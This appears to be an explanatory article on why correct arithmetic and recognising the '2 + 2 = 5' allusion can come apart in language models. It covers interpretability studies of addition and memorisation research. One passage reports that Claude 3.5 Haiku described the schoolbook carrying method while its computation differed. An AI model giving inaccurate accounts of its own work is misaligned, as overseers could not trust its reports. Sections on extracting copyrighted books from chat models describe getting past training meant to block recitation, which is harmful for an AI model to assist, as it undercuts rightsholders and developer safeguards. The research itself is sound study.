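# Answering "2 + 2" and recognising "2 + 2 = 5": why correct arithmetic and cultural recognition can come apart in language models

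## What does "2 + 2 = 5" mean, and what would it take to handle it correctly?

"2 + 2 = 5" is a false equation that has become a cultural reference. Writers have used it as an example of an obvious falsehood since at least 1728. Most readers today connect it with *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, George Orwell's 1949 novel about a totalitarian state whose citizens must believe whatever the ruling Party declares. The equation is a small, convenient test case for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because handling it well takes both arithmetic and cultural knowledge. A model must know that 2 + 2 is 4 and recognise that people who write "2 + 2 = 5" usually know it is false. It may have one of these abilities without the other.

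An *arithmetic answer* is the number a model gives when it treats a string of characters as a sum. *Reference recognition* means identifying the string as an allusion to a particular work, event or joke.

### One string in four settings

If a user types only "2 + 2 =", the right reply is 4, and a paragraph about Orwell would be clutter. If the user types "True or false: 2 + 2 = 5", the right reply is "false". A brief mention of Orwell's novel would be harmless there but unnecessary.

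Suppose a student wants help with the style of an essay on propaganda that contains the sentence "By the end of the trials, 2 + 2 = 5". A model that changes the 5 to a 4 corrects the arithmetic but ruins the sentence by removing the allusion. A good reply leaves the equation alone, or perhaps suggests making the allusion clearer for readers who might miss it.

Finally, a user might ask where "2 + 2 = 5" comes from. This user wants the title of the novel and, ideally, some of the phrase's earlier history. Replying "It equals 4" would be true but would not answer the question.

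So the right reply is a number in one context and a book title in another, even though the characters barely change. *Contextual understanding* here means using the surrounding text to decide whether the sum, the allusion or both matter, and replying accordingly. This definition covers only what a model does with a prompt, and leaves open whether anything inside the model counts as understanding in a richer sense.

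### Where the phrase comes from

Ephraim Chambers's *Cyclopædia* of 1728 used "two and two make five" as an example of a proposition too absurd to affirm. Later writers used it in political arguments. In 1789 the French pamphleteer Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès complained that 200,000 people out of 26 million made up two-thirds of the nation's "common will", and compared this to claiming that two and two make five. In 1852 Victor Hugo, attacking the vote that ratified Napoleon III's coup, argued that millions of votes for the equation would not make it true.

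The narrator of Fyodor Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground* (1864) grants that twice two makes four is an excellent thing, but finds that twice two makes five is "sometimes a very charming thing, too". For him, the wrong sum stands for the freedom to refuse what reason dictates. Soviet propaganda later used the equation optimistically. After Stalin announced that the first five-year plan would finish in four years, the artist Yakov Guminer made a 1931 poster on which 2 + 2, plus the workers' enthusiasm, equalled 5.

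In a 1939 book review, Orwell imagined an age in which two and two would make five whenever the Leader said so, and he repeated the idea in a 1943 essay about Nazi attitudes to truth. In his novel *1984* (1949), it first comes up when Winston Smith, a clerk who falsifies old newspapers for a living, worries that "in the end the Party would announce that two and two made five". He then writes in his diary that freedom is the freedom to say that two plus two make four. Dostoevsky's narrator takes nearly the opposite view and finds his freedom in two plus two making five.

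The worry comes true in the third part of the book. O'Brien, a Party official, holds up four fingers and has Winston tortured until he reports five. According to the study guide LitCharts, Winston really does see five fingers by the end, so his answer is more than a forced lie. The equation appears in digits in the last chapter, which History Hit's *1984 by George Orwell* reprints in full. Winston, released and broken, sits in a café over a chess problem and "almost unconsciously" traces 2+2=5 in the dust on the table.

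In a 2009 introduction to Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the novelist Robert Harris lists "2 + 2 = 5" with Big Brother and Newspeak among the book's additions to the collective imagination, and remarks that millions of people who have never read Orwell know what "Orwellian" means. Radiohead opened their 2003 album *Hail to the Thief* with a song called "2 + 2 = 5". In 2020 Kareem Carr, then a doctoral student in biostatistics, started an argument on social media by suggesting that people should respond to the equation by asking for the speaker's definitions and axioms.

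For nearly four decades, though, most British copies of the novel lacked the 5. Moore (2020), in *Which edition of George Orwell's most famous novel is on your shelf*, traced the digit through a large private collection of old printings. The first impression, of June 1949, had it. The second, of March 1950, two months after Orwell's death, had "2+2=" followed by a blank. A third impression restored the 5, but it was missing again when the publisher reset the whole book in December 1950, and apart from one scholarly edition, British copies lacked it until 1987. American editions always had it.

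Opinions differ about why the 5 disappeared. Peter Davison, who edited the restored text, blamed the printers. In *A Note on the Text*, Davison (1989) says the 5 dropped out of the forme, the frame that holds the type. He dated the accident to 1951, but Moore's copies rule out that date. The writer Dennis Glover suspects that Orwell, then dying, asked for the change to leave Winston a little hope. The digit went missing twice, which somewhat supports Glover's view, though he allows that the typesetters may have checked their new layout against the faulty second impression. A printer's error seems more likely, because Orwell's typescript and proofs have the 5 and no record of a request to remove it has been found.

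The difference between editions still confuses readers. In *Orwell's glimmer, Winston's arithmetic* (2019), an exchange of letters, Heenan, Jackson and Tyrrell disagree about what the book says. Jackson has a 1956 American paperback with the 5, Tyrrell has a 1979 Penguin with the blank, and both are reading their copies correctly. Penguin now advertises the restored digit as a feature of its current edition.

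Apart from its spacing, the bare "2 + 2 =" is the line that most British readers of the novel saw between 1950 and 1987, even though it looks the least like a reference of the four settings. Translations add more variants, such as the 2×2=5 that Moore found in older German editions. The reference has no single spelling, so a model that recognises only one has learned less than it seems to have.

### Four possible outcomes

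Suppose a pupil writes a prompt that calls for both arithmetic and cultural recognition: "My history teacher put 2 + 2 = 5 on the board before a lesson on Stalin. Is that right, and why would she write it?" The reply can get the sum right or wrong, and it can recognise the reference or miss it.

| | Reference recognised | Reference missed |
|---|---|---|
| **Sum right** | "No, it's 4. She may mean the Soviet slogan about finishing a five-year plan in four years, or the line in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*." | "No, it's 4. She probably made a slip, or wanted to see who was paying attention." |
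| **Sum wrong** | "Yes, 2 + 2 is 5. It's also a famous line from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*." | "Yes, that's right. She was probably warming the class up with some easy arithmetic." |

The reply at the top right is difficult for an evaluator because it is fluent, correct about the number and plausible about the teacher. A marker who checked only the arithmetic would give it full marks. The absurd-looking reply at the bottom left is what we would expect when a famous wrong answer displaces the right one.

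A marker who accepted only Orwell as the reference would wrongly penalise a reply that named the Soviet slogan, which suits a lesson on Stalin at least as well.

A bigger problem with the word "missed" is that a model can recognise a reference and rightly leave it out. A bare 4 in reply to "2 + 2 =" looks the same whether or not the model could have named the novel, so it doesn't show whether the model recognised the reference. To find out, an evaluator has to ask directly, write a prompt that nobody could answer well without knowing the reference, or look for traces of it inside the network.

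A model can just as easily make the opposite error and treat a sum as an allusion. If it brings up totalitarianism when a seven-year-old wants her homework checked, it has recognised the phrase but misread the situation. But if a user pastes in the café scene up to the point where Winston's finger touches the dust, and asks for the next line as Orwell wrote it, the model should write 2+2=5, because 2+2=4 would misquote him.

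### How a language model produces a reply

A language model works on *tokens*, short chunks of text such as a common word, a piece of a rarer word, a digit or a punctuation mark. A separate program, the tokeniser, splits the text into tokens and gives each one an identifying number. Small details such as spaces can change the splits, so "2 + 2 = 5" and the novel's "2+2=5" may reach the model as different sequences of tokens. "Two and two make five" produces yet another sequence.

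The model's basic operation is *next-token prediction*. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

$$P(x_t \mid x_1, x_2, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the next token and the others are the tokens before it. The software picks a token, usually one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and runs the model again. After "2 + 2 =", to use illustrative figures, a model might give 4 a probability of 0.97 and 5 a probability of 0.01. If the café scene came before the same characters, 5 could become more likely than 4.

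Models acquire these probabilities from a *training corpus*, a very large collection of text that includes web pages, books and computer code. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal settings, its weights, so as to reduce a penalty on each passage:

$$L = -\sum_t \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The token that actually came next adds about 0.03 to the penalty if the model gave it a probability of 0.97, and about 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01. The formula has no term for truth, so predicting 4 lowers the penalty on a page from a school workbook, while predicting 5 lowers it on the last chapter of an American copy of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. To do well on both, a model has to distinguish between the two kinds of page.

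At the end of this stage, the network is a *base model*, which continues text. Given "2 + 2 =", it may produce 4 and then go on to "3 + 3 =". To get a *chat model*, developers train the network further on example conversations, judgements of which replies are better and tasks with checkable answers. This second stage shapes when a model volunteers background, corrects a user or keeps its reply short. If a chat model never mentions Orwell, it may have learned to be brief, and its base model may still have recognised "2 + 2 = 5".

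Researchers can also examine a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Activations change with the prompt, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends. *Ablation* means switching off part of the network to see what it contributes, for instance by setting some activations to zero or to their average value. If a model stops adding correctly after an ablation but still names the novel, the ablated part mattered for the sum but was not needed to recognise the reference, at least on the prompts tested.

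The distinction matters because a model can reach a correct reply in more than one way. A *memorised answer* is one that the model reproduces from its training text without working it out from the input. "2 + 2 = 4" is so common in writing that a correct 4 could easily be memorised, so it is very little evidence that the model can add. Recognising a quotation does depend on memory, so the same objection doesn't apply there.

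*Surface pattern matching* means responding to the wording or format of a prompt in a way that fails when a small change in wording changes the meaning. Suppose a user quotes the remark that twice two makes five is sometimes a very charming thing, and asks which novel it comes from. A model that answers *Nineteen Eighty-Four* has matched the famous equation and ignored the rest of the sentence, which is Dostoevsky's. Similarly, if a user stipulates that "+" means "add the two numbers and then add one more", 2 + 2 = 5 becomes true, and a model that still replies "false" has ignored the new definition.

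### Dissociation

In the study of brain injury, a *dissociation* is a case where one ability succeeds and another fails, as when a patient can still read but can no longer write. The simplest example in a language model would be answering "2 + 2" correctly but failing to recognise "2 + 2 = 5" as a cultural reference.

A single dissociation is weak evidence that two abilities are separate, because one task may just be harder than the other. A small model might answer 2 + 2 correctly but fail to recognise the quotation simply because its small size limits it on most tasks. In a *double dissociation*, one model or ablation preserves the arithmetic but loses the reference, and another does the reverse. Difficulty alone does not easily explain that pattern, since each task would have to be harder than the other. Even then, the two abilities can share much of the same machinery, so a double dissociation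 does not show that a network has one compartment for sums and another for novels.

The second half of that pattern is hard to find with this equation because current models almost never get a bare 2 + 2 wrong. The "sum wrong" row of the table is nearly empty unless someone interferes with the network or puts misleading text around the sum. No published benchmark appears to score both abilities on a single string, either. Most of the relevant evidence therefore comes from similar examples, such as longer sums, other quotations, and familiar puzzles with a detail changed.

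## How does a language model get from "2 + 2 =" to 4?

A correct 4 doesn't show whether a model can add or has memorised "2 + 2 = 4", and the same is true of every other sum of two single digits. There are only 100 such sums, from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9, and a large training corpus almost certainly contains all of them many times, so a model could get every one right from a memorised table of 100 entries.

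People rely on such a table too. Most adults remember that 2 + 2 is 4 rather than counting up to it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) mentions in passing that many people have memorised the addition table for one-digit numbers. Looking up a small sum is not a failing, since schoolbook addition itself combines a memorised table of single-digit sums with a rule for applying it column by column. Language models can add, and in 2026 they proved research-level theorems, but how they reach the answer to a sum is still an open question.

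To find out, some researchers have searched the training text for longer sums that a model gets right, and others have looked inside the network while it adds.

### Searching the training text for sums

There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, too many for most of the additions to appear in ordinary writing. OpenAI used such problems to test GPT-3, an ancestor of the models behind ChatGPT. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model, researchers gave it 2,000 random problems of each type, with some solved examples in the prompt. GPT-3 got all the two-digit additions right, 80.2% of the three-digit ones, about a quarter of the four-digit ones and about a tenth of the five-digit ones.

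The researchers then ran an early form of contamination test, searching the training data for their three-digit problems written with a plus or minus sign or in words. They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3 had answered about 1,600 of the additions correctly, so it could have copied at most 17 of those answers from text in these forms. The search would have missed sums with the numbers in the opposite order or set out in a column, but these seem unlikely to account for the other 1,580 or so correct answers. The result doesn't apply to 2 + 2, which the same search would have found many times.

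GPT-3 often failed to carry a 1, which the researchers took as a second sign that it was attempting the calculation and not recalling the answer from a memorised table.

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, were less convinced that models of that generation could calculate. They reasoned that a model that had learned arithmetic should be about as accurate with uncommon numbers as with common ones. They could test this on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, because EleutherAI had published the 800 gigabytes of text it was trained on. They counted how often each number occurred in that text, then gave GPT-J 5,000 additions and 5,000 multiplications, with a first number below 100 and a second number from 1 to 50. They compared its accuracy on the most common tenth of first numbers with that on the least common tenth.

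With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 88.2% of the additions right, and its accuracy was 16.8 percentage points higher for common numbers than for uncommon ones. It got only 35.9% of the multiplications right, with a gap of 77.6 points. The gaps grew to 21.9 and 89.9 points when the researchers instead counted how often the first number appeared within a few words of the correct answer. We would expect this if the model were partly recalling which numbers go together.

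But the gaps are correlations, and recall is only one possible cause. Small and round numbers are common in print and also easy to calculate with. A network may also learn to represent a number more precisely when it appears more often in the training data, which would help with calculation as well as recall. The smaller gap for addition still suggests that GPT-J depended less on recall when adding than when multiplying. GPT-3 and GPT-J are long obsolete, and neither study could show what happened inside the network between receiving the sum and producing the answer.

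### Two paths to 95

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced part of that process in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company released in October 2024. The model has many layers. In each layer, *attention* moves information between token positions, and simple units called *neurons* process the information at each position. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for the neurons, made of 30 million *features*, which more often respond to one recognisable thing. They could then draw an *attribution graph* for a single prompt, which shows the active features and how strongly each one raises or lowers the others.

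They gave the model the prompt "calc: 36+59=". Its graph shows two paths running side by side.

One path estimates the size of the answer. Features that respond to numbers in roughly the right range help activate a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which then activates a feature for sums near 92.

The other path finds only the last digit of the sum. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

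The two paths then combine. The model answers 95 because it is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The graph shows no step in which the model carries a 1. Forgetting to carry would give 85, but in Claude 3.5 Haiku the estimate of size seems to prevent that mistake, because 85 is too small.

The researchers call features that respond to a pair of inputs *lookup-table features*. A little algebra shows why a network needs something like them. Suppose a single unit adds up a contribution $u(a)$ from the first number and a contribution $v(b)$ from the second, and activates when the total passes a threshold. Could it detect every pair that adds up to 4? It would have to activate for 1 + 3 and for 3 + 1. But

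$$[u(1)+v(3)] + [u(3)+v(1)] = [u(1)+v(1)] + [u(3)+v(3)]$$

If both totals on the left pass the threshold, at least one of those on the right must pass it too, so the unit also activates for 1 + 1 or for 3 + 3. The network needs an intermediate step, such as a table of particular pairs.

If the same circuit handles 2 + 2, the entry for adding two numbers that end in 2 supplies the last digit, 4, and the size estimate only has to distinguish 4 from 14. The model would then get the answer mostly by lookup, but it would be using an entry that also serves 32 + 42 rather than reproducing the phrase "2 + 2 = 4". It would therefore be both looking up and calculating, because this method of calculation includes a lookup.

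The feature for a 6 and a 9 was also active in text with no plus sign. One example was a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. Another was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the feature was active just before the year of publication, 1995. That year is the sum of 36 and 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model's predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the model uses the feature to work out the year, because a model that had only memorised the citation should still have predicted 1995.

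The example in these experiments closest to "2 + 2 =" is the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", which the model correctly completes with 27. Features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9. When other features indicate that a multiplication follows, the features for 4 + 5 also contribute to the next step of the calculation. Even a single-digit sum can therefore have different effects depending on its context.

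The method shows only part of what happens. Lindsey's team report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. The graph also describes the stand-in, which imitates the original model imperfectly, so interventions on the original model, such as the change from 1995 to 1998, are stronger evidence than the graph.

### The model's explanation of its method

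Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in ordinary conversation, then asked how it had got the answer. Its reply described the method taught in schools: adding the ones to make 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens to make 95. The researchers drew a graph for the 95 in that conversation and found the same features as before, so the graph showed a different method from the one the model had described.

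Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, suggests why the model's explanation doesn't match its method. The model learned to explain sums from explanations written by people, nearly all of which describe carrying. It learned to do sums through training that adjusted its weights until its answers were right, and this didn't require its method to match the explanation.

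The graph captures only part of the computation, so the model could have done some carrying that the graph missed. But the model's explanation left out the estimate of size and the separate treatment of the last digit, both of which the researchers found. An evaluator therefore learns little by asking a model whether it remembered 4 or worked it out.

### Numbers as positions on circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began with how a network represents a number. They tested three open models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B, on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, including 2 + 2. GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

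When they fed GPT-J single numbers, they found that one part of its activations changed steadily with the size of the number. Other parts rose and fell in cycles that repeated every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark added a cycle of 100, partly because people write numbers in base ten, and described the activations $h_a$ for a number $a$ with one formula:

$$h_a = C\left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right]_{T = 2,\,5,\,10,\,100}$$

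Here $T$ is the length of a cycle and $C$ is a matrix fitted to the activations. In effect, each number has a place on a straight line and on each of four circles. On a circle with cycle length $T$, the number $a$ sits at an angle of $360° \times a/T$. To add two numbers, the network adds their angles, as if turning the hand of a clock.

For 2 + 2, the angles work out as follows. Full turns don't count, so 360° is the same as 0°.

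| Cycle | Angle for 2 | Angle for 2 + angle for 2 | Numbers at that angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0, 2, 4, 6 and all other even numbers |
| 5 | 144° | 288° | 4, 9, 14, 19 and so on |
| 10 | 72° | 144° | 4, 14, 24, 34 and so on |
| 100 | 7.2° | 14.4° | 4, 104, 204 and so on |

Two numbers below 100 add up to at most 198, so only 4 and 104 fit all four circles. The straight-line part indicates a small number, which leaves 4.

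The circles with shorter cycles make neighbouring numbers easier to tell apart. In theory, the circle with a cycle of 100 would be enough on its own, but neighbours on it are only 3.6° apart, and a network's activations are imprecise. Neighbours are 36° apart on the circle with a cycle of 10 and on opposite sides of the circle with a cycle of 2, which makes it hard to confuse 4 with 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested what happens without this redundancy by adding numbers along a straight line that they had fitted to GPT-J's activations. The line fitted almost perfectly but gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100, whereas GPT-J itself got more than 80% right.

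The formula stores cosines and sines, so a network can't simply add two angles. It needs something like the rule $\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$. For the circle with a cycle of 10, both angles are 72° and the rule gives

$$\cos 144° = (0.309 \times 0.309) - (0.951 \times 0.951) \approx -0.809$$

Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that GPT-J uses a rule of this kind. They could not isolate that step, but they located the stages around it. Attention carries the two numbers to the end of the prompt, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 build the pattern for the sum, and neurons in layers 19 to 27 turn that pattern into an answer.

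To test whether GPT-J uses the circles, the researchers changed the first number in a sum, then overwrote the model's activations for that number with the pattern their formula gives for the original number. At the layer where this worked best, the score of the original answer rose by 7.21. Pasting in the model's real activations for the original number raised it by 8.34, while using a polynomial with as many terms as the formula raised it by only 3.09. So the circles hold most of the information about a number that GPT-J uses in addition. The evidence for the later step, in which the network builds the pattern for the sum, is weaker in Llama 3.1-8B than in GPT-J or Pythia, and Llama may use other methods as well.

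GPT-J's errors are a reason to be cautious about OpenAI's argument from forgotten carries. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. An answer that is 10 too low looks like a failure to carry. If GPT-J were forgetting to carry, these answers should be more common when the last digits add up to 10 or more, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant difference. They think GPT-J goes wrong later, when it turns the pattern for the sum into an answer, because numbers exactly 10 away fit the shorter cycles just as well. GPT-3 is a different model and may really have forgotten to carry, but a mistake that resembles a pupil's is weak evidence that the model uses the pupil's method.

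### Many partial rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined individual neurons in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two versions of Llama 3. They found a less orderly process, in which many of the neurons that matter for arithmetic act like simple rules of thumb. One neuron in Llama 3-8B, for example, is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the result has a particular remainder when divided by a given number. For 226 − 68, several such neurons each raise the score of 158 a little, and together they make it the answer.

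About 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance on each operation. The researchers could match 91% of these neurons to a rule that a person would recognise. They then switched off all the neurons for one type of rule at a time. Accuracy on sums to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, and it fell less on other sums. The model still answered most of the affected sums correctly because each sum depends on several rules at once. Switching off neurons from several of the rules that applied to a given sum lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number from rules that didn't apply.

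Nikankin's team conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. Each heuristic is a memorised rule that applies to many sums, including ones that were not in the training text. For 2 + 2, the heuristics might include rules for two even numbers, results below 10 and results that end in 4. This list is only an illustration, because the team did not trace that sum.

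These accounts agree on a good deal. A rule for even numbers is a cycle of 2, a rule for numbers that end in 4 is a cycle of 10, and rules about ranges do the same job as the rough estimate in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They disagree about whether one tidy operation lies behind all the rules. Kantamneni and Tegmark believe that it does, and they call it an algorithm. They tested this by replacing GPT-J's most important neurons with mathematical approximations based on the circles, which preserved about 75% of the real neurons' performance. Nikankin and colleagues regard cycles as only part of a larger mixture. The missing quarter and Llama's weaker fit make the mixture more plausible as a complete description, even if the circles explain where many of the rules come from.

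A method built from such rules may not work for numbers of every length. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) tested Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, on adding numbers of up to nine digits. The researchers chose addition because they expected a model that did it well to have learned a general rule, but they found that Gemma-2-2b had not. Models also differ in how they split numbers into tokens. Llama 3 represents 226 as one token, while the Gemma 2 models use a separate token for each digit and have to combine them before they can use the number's size. An account of addition in one model may therefore be wrong for another, and the largest models of 2026 may not add the way GPT-J did.

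### Information that a network holds but does not use

Researchers often look for a quantity inside a network by training a *linear probe*, a simple formula fitted to predict the quantity from the network's activations. Nikankin and colleagues used one to show that the correct answer becomes readable about halfway through Llama 3-8B. However, a probe can read a quantity even if the network doesn't use it.

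Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, give a clear example of how that conclusion can fail. They trained small networks from scratch to find one digit of a number written in another base. Each network received a number $N$, a base $B$ and a position $D$, and had to produce

$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

which means dividing $N$ by $B^D$, rounding down and taking the remainder after division by $B$. For $N = 255$, $B = 16$ and $D = 1$, the division gives 15.94, rounding down gives 15, and the remainder is 15. The networks got 99.83% of new combinations right. Probes could read the intermediate result $N/B^D$ almost perfectly at the position where the prompt gives $D$, so the networks seemed to be following the formula.

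Darade and Thorat then replaced the information that attention carried from this position to the answer with information from a different prompt. Using a prompt with a different $N$ or $B$ never changed the answer, although it should have if the answer depended on $N/B^D$ from this position. When only $D$ differed, the answer switched to the other prompt's in 99.84% of cases. The intermediate result was therefore present at this position, but attention carried only $D$ from there to the answer. Some of the intermediate quantities could even be read fairly well from untrained networks.

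Although these networks were not language models and their task was not addition, the warning also applies to probing a language model as it reads "2 + 2 =". A probe could detect a 4 inside the model even if the model did not use it to produce its answer. The accounts of addition above have stronger support because each team changed or removed part of the network and saw the answer change.

### Removing the weights behind recitation

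A more direct test of whether arithmetic depends on memorised text is to damage a model's memory for text and see whether it can still add. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at the research company Goodfire did this with the open model OLMo-2 7B in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025).

The researchers needed to find and remove the weights that matter for recitation without harming everything else. They used *curvature*, which is how sharply the training penalty rises when the weights change slightly in a given direction. Directions that many texts depend on have high curvature on average. A direction that matters only for one memorised passage may have high curvature for that passage, but it adds little to an average over millions of tokens. They measured average curvature over about 20 million tokens and removed the low-curvature directions from three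 of the model's 32 layers. They then tested how much of its original accuracy the model kept.

| Type of task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics that relies on arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Arithmetic declined more than any other skill except recitation itself. In one word problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The damaged model wrote out the same steps as the original and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but answered 220 instead of 260.

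Merullo and colleagues do not treat this as proof that the model had memorised its sums, because precise calculation may depend on specialised directions that few other tasks use, and these would also have low average curvature. The circles that Kantamneni and Tegmark described could depend on such directions. The figures are also evidence against the simplest memorisation account, in which the model stores sums the way it stores passages. If that were right, arithmetic should have fallen almost as far as recitation did, but the model kept about two-thirds of its arithmetic performance.

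Very common sums may be an exception. In tests by Merullo's team, accuracy hardly changed on the most common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% on one of the least common, the chief executive of a company. If sums behave like facts, "2 + 2 = 4" would be one of the last sums that a damaged model lost, even if the model had only memorised it, so answering 4 would not show that the model could add.

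The researchers also gave the model 512 historical quotations, each missing its last eight tokens. The model completed 99.9% of them exactly before the change and only 16.1% afterwards. The change therefore removed most of its ability to finish quotations but left most of its arithmetic, which is a dissociation in one direction. However, a model that can't finish a quotation word for word might still recognise it, just as a person who has forgotten how a line ends may still know which book it comes from.

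## How does a model recognise a quotation, and how is recognition measured?

Someone who knows a quotation may be able to recite the rest of it, name its source, recognise an altered version, or explain its purpose in a new setting. People often have one of these abilities without the others, and the same can be true of a language model. A test of one ability is therefore weak evidence about the rest.

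| Ability | A test using "2 + 2 = 5" | A successful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation | Supply the café scene up to the moment Winston's finger touches the dust | "2+2=5", then Orwell's next sentences |
| Attribution | Ask where "2 + 2 = 5" comes from | *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, ideally with some earlier history |
| Recognising an altered allusion | Supply a newspaper column saying that two and two now make whatever the minister needs | Mentions Orwell's equation, although the 5 has gone |
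| Explanation | Ask why the columnist chose that phrase | It accuses the minister of expecting people to accept obvious falsehoods |

Researchers have measured continuation most precisely, because a program can score it by comparing two texts. Copyright lawsuits have also given them a strong reason to study it.

### How much of the novel do models hold?

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured how much of 200 books 14 models could continue word for word. Anyone can download these models' weights, so the researchers could calculate the probability of a continuation without waiting for a model to write it. They divided each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens and worked out the probability that a model given the first 50 tokens would produce the next 50 exactly:

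$$p = \prod_{t=51}^{100} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The researchers counted a passage as memorised if $p$ was at least 0.1%. This is a strict threshold, because to reach it a model has to give the right token a probability of about 87%, on average, fifty times in a row. As a check, they ran the same test on books published after the models were trained. In one 2025 novel, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotes, no passage had a probability above a ten-trillionth of one per cent.

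Most of the models had memorised very little of most of the books, but *Nineteen Eighty-Four* was an exception. The table gives the share of the book's text that fell inside at least one memorised continuation.

| Model | Developer | Share of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* memorised |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Meta | 81.2% |
| Llama 1 65B | Meta | 67.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Alibaba | 30.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | Google | 19.2% |
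| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek V1 67B | DeepSeek | 12.5% |
| Phi 4 | Microsoft | 5.1% |
| Pythia 12B | EleutherAI | 1.9% |

Cooper and colleagues conclude that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the whole novel. The copy they tested also contained an editor's foreword and an appendix that the model had not memorised, which probably accounts for much of the missing 19%. Yet the same model could continue only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, the collection of nearly 200,000 books that supplied the test texts. An average over many books is therefore almost no guide to how much of a famous one a model has memorised. Memorisation depends on a model's size, as the two Llama 3.1 models show, but also on its training. DeepSeek V1 67B is slightly larger than Llama 1 65B but had memorised less than a fifth as much of Orwell's novel.

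Microsoft did not train Phi 4 on whole copyrighted books. When Cooper and colleagues tested it on *We Were Eight Years in Power*, a book of essays by Ta-Nehisi Coates, it could continue only a few famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and from a speech by Barack Obama. It presumably learned them from other sources. The seven largest models in the study had all memorised the same two passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both of which contain lines that many websites quote. A model could likewise learn "2 + 2 = 5" from study guides, essays and song lyrics without being trained on *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

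This method can't test the equation by itself, because a string of about five tokens is too short to distinguish memorisation from chance. An evaluator could supply the café scene and check whether the model gives 5 a high probability. But a high probability could come from memorising the page, inferring the 5 from the plot, or just training on many instances of "2+2=5". A model that had memorised one of the British printings without the 5 might even leave a blank.

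Commercial chat models are harder to study because their developers keep the weights private and train the models not to recite copyrighted books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025, counting only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. They recovered more than 94% of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. These figures do not show which models memorised more, because the settings differed between models and GPT-4.1 refused to continue fairly early in its runs.

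A model can score low on reproducing a text it has memorised. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o summaries of passages from 81 copyrighted books and asked it to write the passages out. On average, it reproduced only about 7% of a book's words in runs of five or more, and no run was longer than 26 words. The researchers later recovered far more text from GPT-4o without supplying any of it, so the model had already stored the text. They also found that the base version of Llama 3.1 405B reproduced a great deal of the books while the chat version reproduced very little, apparently because chat training had made the text harder to elicit without erasing it.

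### Naming the source

An older test, the *name cloze*, comes closer to measuring attribution. In *Speak, Memory* (2023), Chang, Soni and colleagues used it to examine which books OpenAI's GPT-4 and ChatGPT had learned about. They took passages of 40 to 60 tokens that each contained one character's name and no other names, removed the name and asked the model to supply it. In one example, someone "dressed and hatted" comes in with a cup of tea, and the correct answer is Gerty. Nothing in the sentence identifies her, so a model that answers correctly must have learned something about the book.

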